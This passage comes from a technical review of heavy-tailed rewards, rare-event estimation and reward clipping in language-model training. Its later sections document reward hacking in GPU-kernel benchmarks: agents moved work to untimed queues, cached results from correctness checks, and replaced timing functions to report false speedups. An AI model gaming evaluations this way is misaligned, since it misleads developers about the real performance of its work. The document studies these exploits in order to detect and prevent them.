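Because their reward models seemed light-tailed, Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-N with artificial errors to see what a heavy tail would do. They used up to 65,536 draws and gave true value twice the standard deviation of the error, except where the error's variance was infinite. With Gaussian errors, true value kept rising as N grew. With log-normal or Student's t errors, it rose and then fell in all six combinations they tried. The decline began at around 100 to 1,000 draws in five of these, and only near the largest N in the sixth. With errors from a Lévy distribution, whose mean is infinite, true value never rose much above zero.

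Kwa and colleagues also trained a language model with one billion parameters. They used an ordinary reward model as the true value and designed a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with more uses of "the" than usual. Later it wrote texts full of "the", and the proxy reward exceeded one billion. Responses had at most 256 tokens, which limited the number of uses of "the" and therefore bounded the error. Training still reached enormous rewards, probably because each additional "the" raised the reward, so the model could improve gradually. Kwa and colleagues caution that the result depends on the training settings and that clipping the reward would have prevented it.

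Zhang and colleagues also created heavy tails in their training experiments, either by applying a power transformation that preserves the ranking of scores or by adding noise from a heavy-tailed Weibull distribution. These experiments show how training responds to a heavy tail, but not whether natural reward models have one.

### Measurements in 2025 and 2026

Some of the clearest evidence for light tails comes from Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*. They took two partial answers to a competition problem, had a one-billion-parameter language model complete each 5,000 times, and scored the results with a Skywork reward model. The scores as a whole were not quite Gaussian, but the top 20% closely matched the upper part of a Gaussian. On a quantile plot, the squared correlation (R²) was 0.996 for one partial answer and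 0.999 for the other. In histograms for nine more partial answers, the upper tail looked similar, even where the rest of the distribution was skewed or had several peaks.

Correlations in quantile plots are almost always high because both sets of values are sorted. Even an exponential tail would have a correlation of about 0.98 with the top 20% of a Gaussian. The measured correlations are therefore weaker evidence for a Gaussian tail than they first appear. They also depend mostly on the hundreds of moderately high scores and only slightly on the few highest.

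Li and colleagues use the Gaussian tail to predict the results of best-of-N from far fewer than N samples. They calculate the mean and variance of the top 10% of scores, find the Gaussian that would produce them, and use it to predict the highest of N scores. If the tail is Gaussian, the error grows only like √(log N), so predictions remain usable far beyond the sample. In their experiments, N was at most 1,000 (6.9 nats), within the range of the 5,000 samples that support the Gaussian assumption.

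Other measurements found two peaks in the reward scores. In *Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025), a language model wrote 1,024 responses to each of nine grade-school mathematics problems. For each problem, the scores fit a mixture of two Gaussians well, which has a light tail. The same pattern appeared with all three reward models in the study. Faria and Smith suspect that training on comparisons separates responses into a preferred and a rejected group, and that each group is Gaussian because a neural network adds up billions of random variables.

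The second part of this explanation is weak because the central limit theorem requires many contributions that are not strongly dependent on each other, with none dominating the sum. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) got much better results when they modeled a transformer's internal activations with Student's t-distributions instead of Gaussians. Sums inside a network can evidently have heavier tails than the Gaussian tails the theorem would imply.

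Yano and colleagues tested whether nine families of distributions fit the scores of correct and incorrect answers separately, using a test that gives extra weight to the tails. The table shows the share of cases that passed when the smallest Skywork reward model scored Pythia-12B's answers to competition problems.

| Distribution | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 45% | 23% |
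| Skewed Gaussian | 65% | 43% |
| Student's t | 44% | 27% |
| Laplace (exponential tails) | 23% | 0% |

No family of distributions fits every case, but allowing for skewness improves the fit much more than allowing for heavy tails. Judging from the published fit statistics, a typical fit used only about 300 incorrect answers, so these tests can measure the tail only down to probabilities of about 1 in 300, or less than 6 nats.

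Yano and colleagues also report the skewness of scores for incorrect answers, using six reward models on three combinations of problems and language models. Twelve of the 18 distributions are skewed to the left, with a longer tail of low scores than of high ones. The largest positive skewness is 0.41, compared with 2 for an exponential distribution. A very rare exploit would not affect these figures, but they show that ordinary high scores are not spread out like a heavy tail.

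A different kind of measurement did find long upper tails. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) reports the scores of every token in a vocabulary shared by several reward models. In every model, most tokens scored low and a few scored far above average. Because every token was scored, the whole reward distribution over this finite set is known, including its maximum, which is rare. But the distribution gives each token equal weight, whereas a base policy would choose some far more often than others. Exhaustive scoring is also feasible only for extremely short outputs.

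### Importance sampling

To estimate much smaller probabilities, one can sample from a different distribution q that produces high scores more often, and then correct for the change. This is importance sampling:

F̄(t) = average under q of [π0(y)/q(y) if U(y) > t, and 0 otherwise].

If q makes an output a million times as likely as π0 does, each occurrence of that output counts as one millionth. The estimate is correct on average as long as q can produce every output that scores above t. The method requires the exact probability of each output, which a language model can calculate. It estimates the total probability of all the high-scoring outputs, unlike the search for one best output.

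Wu and Hilton tested this idea on transformers with one, two and four layers. They drew random inputs from eight simple distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or English words, and estimated how often a particular token would become the model's top prediction. To get reference values, they ran the models on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) inputs. They then chose tokens with probabilities between 10^(−9) and 10^(−5) and limited each method to 65,536 model calls.

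One of their methods samples from

q(x) proportional to p(x) · exp(M(x)/T),

where p is the original input distribution and M is the score that the model gives to the target token. This is exponential tilting, with M as the reward and the constant T in place of β. The same formula that describes an over-optimized policy is therefore useful for finding out how rare its exploits are. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar approach to whole responses, using random walks that sample from tilted distributions.

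Importance sampling fails if q never produces an example, because the estimate is then zero whether the event is rare or impossible. Wu and Hilton therefore also extrapolated from the model's internal activations. Their main extrapolation method splits each sample's activation vector into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion synthetic ones, on the assumption that the two parts are independent. Importance sampling and extrapolation both beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling tended to do best.

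### Splitting a rare event into steps

Parulekar and Liu used the same small models and reference values to test multilevel splitting, which writes a small probability as a product of larger ones. For example, an event with probability 10^(−9) could be split into nine steps, each with probability 1/10. The program starts with a population of samples and sets a threshold that only some of them pass. It copies those samples and changes the copies at random while keeping them above the threshold, then repeats the process with a higher threshold. The estimate is the product of the shares that passed at each step.

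They apply this to activations instead of text because small random changes are easier to make to a vector than to a sentence. The method requires a model of how activations are distributed, and they trace some severe underestimates to errors in that model's tails. When the output set is finite, the method could also assign a positive probability to a score that no text reaches, because a continuous distribution of activations includes vectors that no text produces.

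Among the other methods, importance sampling often found no examples of the rarest events, so it returned an estimate of zero. Recombining activations avoided zeros but overestimated probabilities, especially the smallest ones. Splitting was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token.

These results seem to contradict the earlier ranking, in which importance sampling did best. Part of the difference probably comes from a correction that Wu and Hilton applied to every method's estimates before comparing them. They did this partly because their error measure is undefined for an estimate of zero. They fitted the correction using the true probabilities, so someone who doesn't already know those probabilities couldn't make it.

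The ranking also depends on the error measure. Wu and Hilton use p/q − log(p/q) − 1, where p is the true probability and q is the estimate. An estimate ten times too low gives an error of 6.7, while one ten times too high gives 1.4. Parulekar and Liu find that the method that overestimates beats splitting on this measure. On a measure that weights both kinds of error about equally, splitting does better for the one- and four-layer models and roughly ties for the two-layer model. Developers who want to rule out a dangerous exploit may reasonably prefer estimates that are too high.

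Splitting can also work on text directly. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) proposes shifting the sampling budget toward promising partial responses while the model is still writing them, which requires no additional training. To find a reward exploit, such a method needs some sign in the partial response that a high score is becoming more likely, and a string that earns its reward only with its last token would not provide one.

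### Forecasting the worst prompt

A reward can have a light tail for nearly every prompt and an exploit for a few. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar problem for harmful behavior. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that the model responds to it with that behavior. Jones and colleagues measure this probability for a limited set of queries and use extreme value theory to predict the highest values among the many more queries a deployed model will receive.

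They compared forecasts based on a Gumbel tail with forecasts based on a log-normal distribution, in cases where no evaluation query had crossed the threshold of interest. The Gumbel forecasts predicted quite well how often later queries would cross it. The log-normal forecasts underestimated the extreme values only moderately, but as a result they severely underestimated how often queries would cross the threshold. A small error in the shape of the tail thus caused a large error in a rare probability, as in the earlier table of extrapolations.

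In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell and colleagues combine importance sampling with forecasting. For each query, they modify the model's activations to make harmful responses more common, sample from the modified model, and reweight the results. They then forecast the risk for new queries. If a share r of queries has a risk above some threshold, n independent queries include at least one of these with probability 1 − (1 − r)^n. This is about 63% when r is one in a million and n is one million.

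Developers could apply the same two steps to rewards. They would first estimate the probability of a score above t for each prompt, then forecast the highest such probability over all prompts. The forecast would rely on the assumptions of extreme value theory. It could not predict an exploit that depends on an unusual feature absent from every evaluation prompt.

### Estimating the normalizer

For a KL-penalized policy, the most useful single number may be the normalizer Z, the average of exp(U/β) under π0. It sets the best possible value of the penalized objective, and it also limits the whole tail, because the probability of a reward above t is at most Z · exp(−t/β). In terms of surprisal,

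log(1/F̄(t)) ≥ t/β − log Z.

For example, if β = 0.1 and log Z = 50, a reward above 10 has a surprisal of at least 50 nats. Neither ordinary sampling nor a search for high-scoring strings can guarantee such a lower bound.

Estimating Z by averaging exp(U/β) over ordinary samples works badly when β is small. For a standard Gaussian reward and β = 0.1, log Z is exactly 50, but most of the average comes from scores around 10, which no sample of feasible size contains. One million samples would typically give an estimate of about 35 for log Z.

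Sequential Monte Carlo does better by building many texts in parallel. After each step, the program gives more weight to partial texts that seem likely to earn high rewards, then copies or drops texts according to these weights. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) uses the weights to compute an estimate of Z that is correct on average. The weights also give lower and upper bounds on log Z, each an average over random samples. Each bound differs from log Z by a KL divergence, so the bounds tighten as the sampling gets closer to the tilted policy.

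The lower bound needs only samples that the method generates itself, so if the method never finds a set of exploits, the bound is too low without any warning. A guarantee about the tail requires the upper bound, which is an average over samples from the tilted policy. If that policy concentrates on strings that nobody can find, those samples are unavailable, and samples from an imperfect substitute can make the upper bound too low as well.

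## Which rewards could be effectively heavy-tailed in practice?

Rewards that measure something in the world, such as speed, profit or audience size, are the most likely to be effectively heavy-tailed. Scores from learned reward models have stayed within a narrow range in published measurements, and a pass-or-fail reward has only two values. Kwa and colleagues found light tails in the reward models they tested, but warned that future rewards might be heavy-tailed because many real-world quantities are. The clearest evidence since then comes from attempts to make programs run faster, where measurement flaws have produced false speedups, some of a thousandfold or more.

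### Kinds of reward and their ranges

| Reward | Range | Where extreme scores come from |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | A few units in the models tested | Unusual text that the model misjudges |
| Pass or fail | 0 or 1 | Nowhere, since an exploit scores the same as a real solution |
| Speedup ratio | Near zero to several thousand | Real gains, slow reference programs, noise, faulty timing |
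| Profit or audience size | Many orders of magnitude | Real success, luck, miscounting |

The final layers of a reward model usually bound its score, and even the adversarial search by Kwa and colleagues raised Starling's score by less than 3 points.

With a pass-or-fail reward, the important quantity is the share of passing outputs that are truly good. Exponential tilting preserves the proportions among outputs with equal rewards, so this share is the same at every β. Suppose a weak model solves a programming task honestly 0.1% of the time and passes by copying the reference solution 1% of the time. Then only 9% of its passing outputs are honest, however strong the optimization. If a better model solves the task honestly 20% of the time and still copies 1% of the time, the honest share is 95%.

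*Kevin* (2025), a project that trained language models to write fast programs for graphics processors (GPUs), ran into this problem. In early experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model often copied or called the reference program. When it could not write a correct program itself, these exploits were probably the only outputs with a positive reward, so training reinforced them disproportionately. The researchers switched to a more capable 32-billion-parameter model. The larger model still sometimes rewrote only the easy operations and left the computationally demanding ones to the existing library, so they gave zero reward to any response that used the library's operators.

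### How a speedup gets so large

A speedup is the reference program's running time divided by the new program's. If the new program's measured time could be arbitrarily close to zero, with a roughly constant, positive probability density there, the probability of a time below t would be roughly proportional to t for small t. The probability of a speedup above s would then fall only as 1/s for large s, a power law with exponent 1. Without a cutoff, the mean speedup would be infinite.

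For an honest program, the hardware sets a cutoff on the speedup. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark of 235 GPU problems, estimates the shortest possible running time as the larger of two quantities: the number of arithmetic operations divided by the chip's peak speed, and the amount of data moved divided by the memory bandwidth. If the reference program takes 100 microseconds and this limit is 50 microseconds, no honest speedup can exceed 2.

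Faulty timing removes this cutoff. If the timer reports 0.1 microseconds for the same task, the speedup is 1,000. *SOL-ExecBench* describes several ways AI agents produced such results. Some moved the work to a background thread or a separate queue that the timer didn't cover. Others computed the answer once, during the correctness check, and returned a stored copy during the timed runs. Some replaced the function that reports the elapsed time, so the number format was practically the only limit on the speedup.

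### False speedups in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025, the Japanese startup Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, a system in which language models write and improve programs in CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming GPUs. The company tested the system on KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks with reference programs in the machine learning library PyTorch, and reported a median speedup of 1.52x on 186 of the tasks and speedups of at least 50x on a few operations.

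According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user who examined some of the programs found that they exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code. Sakana AI confirmed that the flaw had let the system avoid the correctness check "in a number of cases" and apologized, in a statement reproduced in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes a similar exploit, in which an empty program passes because the memory it is supposed to fill still contains a correct answer.

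Lange, Sun and colleagues at Sakana AI later studied the problem more systematically in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025). With a new optimizer, they got an average speedup of 3.13x on 200 KernelBench tasks. The average fell to 1.49x after they removed nearly 90 flawed tasks. The evaluation organization METR had earlier identified about 40 problematic tasks. In some flawed tasks, every correct output was close to zero or barely depended on the input, so a program could pass without doing the computation. In others, the reference program was needlessly slow. Lange and colleagues report false speedups of 50x to 120x from such flaws.

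The best-documented case is the reinforcement learning system in *CUDA-L1* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which was trained with speedup as the reward. KernelBench's timer covered only the main queue of GPU work, and 82 of the 250 generated programs (32.8%) moved work to other queues, which made the overall speedup appear to be about 18x. The first version of the paper reported an average of 17.7x and a maximum of 449x, so it apparently included the faulty timings. After corrections, the average was 3.12x, the median 1.42x and the maximum 120x.

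Outside testers helped expose the errors. One wrote on a discussion page for *CUDA-L1* that a group had found missing synchronization, stored results and weak reference programs in every problem it examined. This tester had tried five random problems and found speedups below 1.5 after fixing the measurements and removing optimizations that PyTorch already offers. The *CUDA-L1* team replied that it had fixed the timing and added comparisons with stronger references.

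In the first version of their paper, Li, Sun and colleagues gave a detailed explanation that made one of the largest gains, a speedup of 446, look credible. They switched four optimization techniques on and off for that task. Launching operations as a single group gave a speedup of 2, and managing several queues gave none, but the two together gave 262. They presented such results as evidence that the techniques multiply each other's effects. In the corrected results, no task in the same difficulty class has a speedup above 25, so most of the apparent gain probably came from work that the timer missed.

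*Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports even larger false gains. In early runs on one task, the speedup sometimes exceeded 1,000x. The test program used the same input addresses in every round, so the agent stored the first output and returned it whenever an address came up again. The researchers caught this because the gains were implausible, and they then explicitly forbade such shortcuts in every agent's instructions.

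An earlier version of *SpecBench* (2026) measured how often such gains occur, but not how large they get. The measured score improved without any gain on the real task in 73.8% of KernelBench optimizations and 46.8% of those on ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm problems. The share of such cases rose from 26.4% to 57.8% as the number of optimization steps increased from 10 to 100.

### Outliers or a measured tail?

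These works mostly report outliers and averages. Testing the theory directly would require the survival function of the speedup over many outputs from one base policy on one task.

In the first version of *CUDA-L1*, the ten largest speedups range from 111 to 449 and make up about 60% of the total over all 250 tasks. Applying the Hill estimator to the top nine, with the tenth as the threshold, gives about 0.85, which corresponds to a power law with an exponent of 1.2. That would be a very heavy tail, but the estimate is crude. The six largest speedups come from closely related neural networks and may share one exploit, and all the speedups are for programs that training had already optimized.

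The corrected results are less extreme but still very uneven. A single speedup of 120 accounts for 15% of the total, and without it the average would fall from 3.12 to 2.65.

*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) plots the share of 59 problems on which the best speedup is at least r. This is a survival function, but it uses only the best of up to 40 attempts per problem, after the researchers removed exploits. The curves therefore show how the best speedup without exploits varies across problems, not how often a policy produces an extreme score.

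The same work found that once an agent had exploited a flaw, its later attempts tended to reuse the exploit. An exploit's probability under the base policy can therefore be much lower than its frequency after the first success.

### Why size alone does not identify a false gain

*Agentic Kernel Optimization* also reports speedups of 107 to 5,366 that it treats as genuine. The task was to score a list of items and select the best ones, up to a fixed number. If the list is no longer than that number, the optimized program can select every item without scoring any, while the reference program still scores them all. A cap of 100 would reduce these speedups and the false ones above 1,000 to the same value.

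Whether a gain counts as real can also depend on the reference implementation. Lange and colleagues list a 51x speedup on multiplication by a diagonal matrix as an example of an exploit. The generated program does perform the multiplication, and the speedup is large because the reference uses an inefficient method for a matrix that is mostly zeros. The program would be useful to someone running that reference, but the speedup is weak evidence of skill at optimization.

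Comparing the measured time with the hardware limit works better than capping the speedup at a fixed value. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* flags any time more than 10% below the limit. But an exploit's time can stay above the limit, so the paper also uses a language model to review the code. A legitimate program can occasionally beat the estimated limit too, because the tool that *SOL-ExecBench* uses bases its estimate only on the size of the data and ignores shortcuts that depend on the data's values.

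*CUDA-L1* reruns a program on another GPU of the same type if its speedup exceeds 3 or is more than twice the previous record, and the two results must agree to within 10%. This catches random timing errors, which the team still saw occasionally after measuring each program for up to 30 minutes. The rerun does not catch exploits, which work just as well on the second GPU, so the team used a separate model to compare suspicious programs with a database of known exploits.

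### Clipping, squashing and normalizing

Developers can also transform a reward to limit the influence of extreme values. Clipping replaces every reward above a cap with the cap. Squashing applies a smooth increasing function, such as a logarithm or an S-shaped curve. Normalizing, as in GRPO, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

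Taking the logarithm of a reward with a power-law tail of exponent α gives it an exponential tail, which counts as light. But if the power law has no maximum, the normalizer Z is still infinite for every β of 1/α or less. For a speedup with exponent 1, that means every β up to and including 1. With a maximum, Z is finite, but at a low β the optimal policy still concentrates on the highest scores. *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) therefore takes the logarithm of the speedup and also clips the result at 4 (a speedup of 16) to keep outliers from dominating training.

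To see what a cap does, suppose every ordinary program has a speedup of 1 and an exploit has base probability e^(−20), about two in a billion. The exploit takes over when its extra reward exceeds 20β. The table gives the measured speedup the exploit needs to take over, and the β below which an exploit with a false speedup of 1,000 takes over.

| Reward | Speedup needed at β = 1 | Speedup needed at β = 0.1 | False speedup of 1,000 takes over below |
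|---|---|---|---|
| Speedup | 21 | 3 | β = 50 |
| Speedup, clipped at 16 | No speedup is enough | 3 | β = 0.75 |
| Base-2 logarithm of speedup | About one million | 4 | β = 0.5 |
| Base-2 logarithm, clipped at 4 | No speedup is enough | 4 | β = 0.2 |

At β = 1, the cap of 16 prevents the takeover, because the exploit needs 20 in extra reward and can gain at most 15. At β = 0.1, the exploit needs only 2, so the cap does not prevent the takeover. A cap prevents a takeover only if the largest extra reward it allows, divided by β, is less than the exploit's surprisal.

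Clipping also gives every speedup above the cap the same reward, as a pass-or-fail test would. With a cap of 16, for example, a false speedup of 1,000 gets the same reward as a real speedup of 20.

Squashing provides a firm bound only if its assumptions hold. *SOL-ExecBench* uses the score

(Tb − Tmin) / [(T − Tmin) + (Tb − Tmin)],

where T is the measured time, Tb the time of a baseline program and Tmin the hardware limit. The score is 0.5 at the baseline and 1 at the limit. With Tb = 100 and Tmin = 50, however, the formula reduces to 50/T, so a faulty measurement of T = 0.05 would give a score of 1,000. The benchmark avoids this by sending any time below the limit to an audit.

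Normalizing limits an outlier's influence but can hide real differences among the other rewards. Suppose one of 16 programs has a false speedup of 1,000 and the others have speedups between 1 and 2. The outlier's normalized reward is only about 3.9, as in the earlier example, but the difference between speedups of 1 and 2 shrinks to 0.004. The model therefore learns almost nothing about which of the other programs are faster. Clipping speedups at 16 before normalizing increases that difference to about 0.3, though the outlier's normalized reward hardly changes.

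*CUDA-L1* clips normalized rewards at 1.5. Li, Sun and colleagues justify this threshold by saying that a speedup of 1.5 is already significant, but normalized rewards are measured in standard deviations, not speedup. The order of the steps also matters, and the paper leaves it unclear. If 15 of 16 rewards are equal and one is higher, normalizing again after clipping returns the high one to 3.9, which undoes the clipping. The published comparison of training variants doesn't include one without clipping, so the effect of clipping is unknown.

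### When large gains are real

For the stock-trading agent that Kwa and colleagues describe, a few huge gains or losses can decide whether a strategy is good. The table uses three invented strategies to show the harm that clipping each trade's profit to between −1 and 1 can do.

| Strategy | Profit on 99% of trades | Profit on 1% of trades | Average profit | Average clipped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
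| Steady | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rare large gain | −0.1 | 100 | 0.90 | −0.09 |
| Rare large loss | 0.6 | −1,000 | −9.4 | 0.58 |

The clipped reward ranks the ruinous strategy first and the most profitable one last. Capping only the gains would correctly put the ruinous strategy last, but the agent would still avoid the rare large gain.

Clipping costs less when the reward is only a stand-in for the real goal, as the score can be in Atari games.

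When the reward is a measured quantity such as profit, the harm from capping it depends on whether real gains or measurement errors have the heavier tail. If the two are independent and one has a much heavier tail, extreme scores almost always come from that one. A cap then removes mostly false gains if the errors have the heavier tail, and mostly real gains otherwise.
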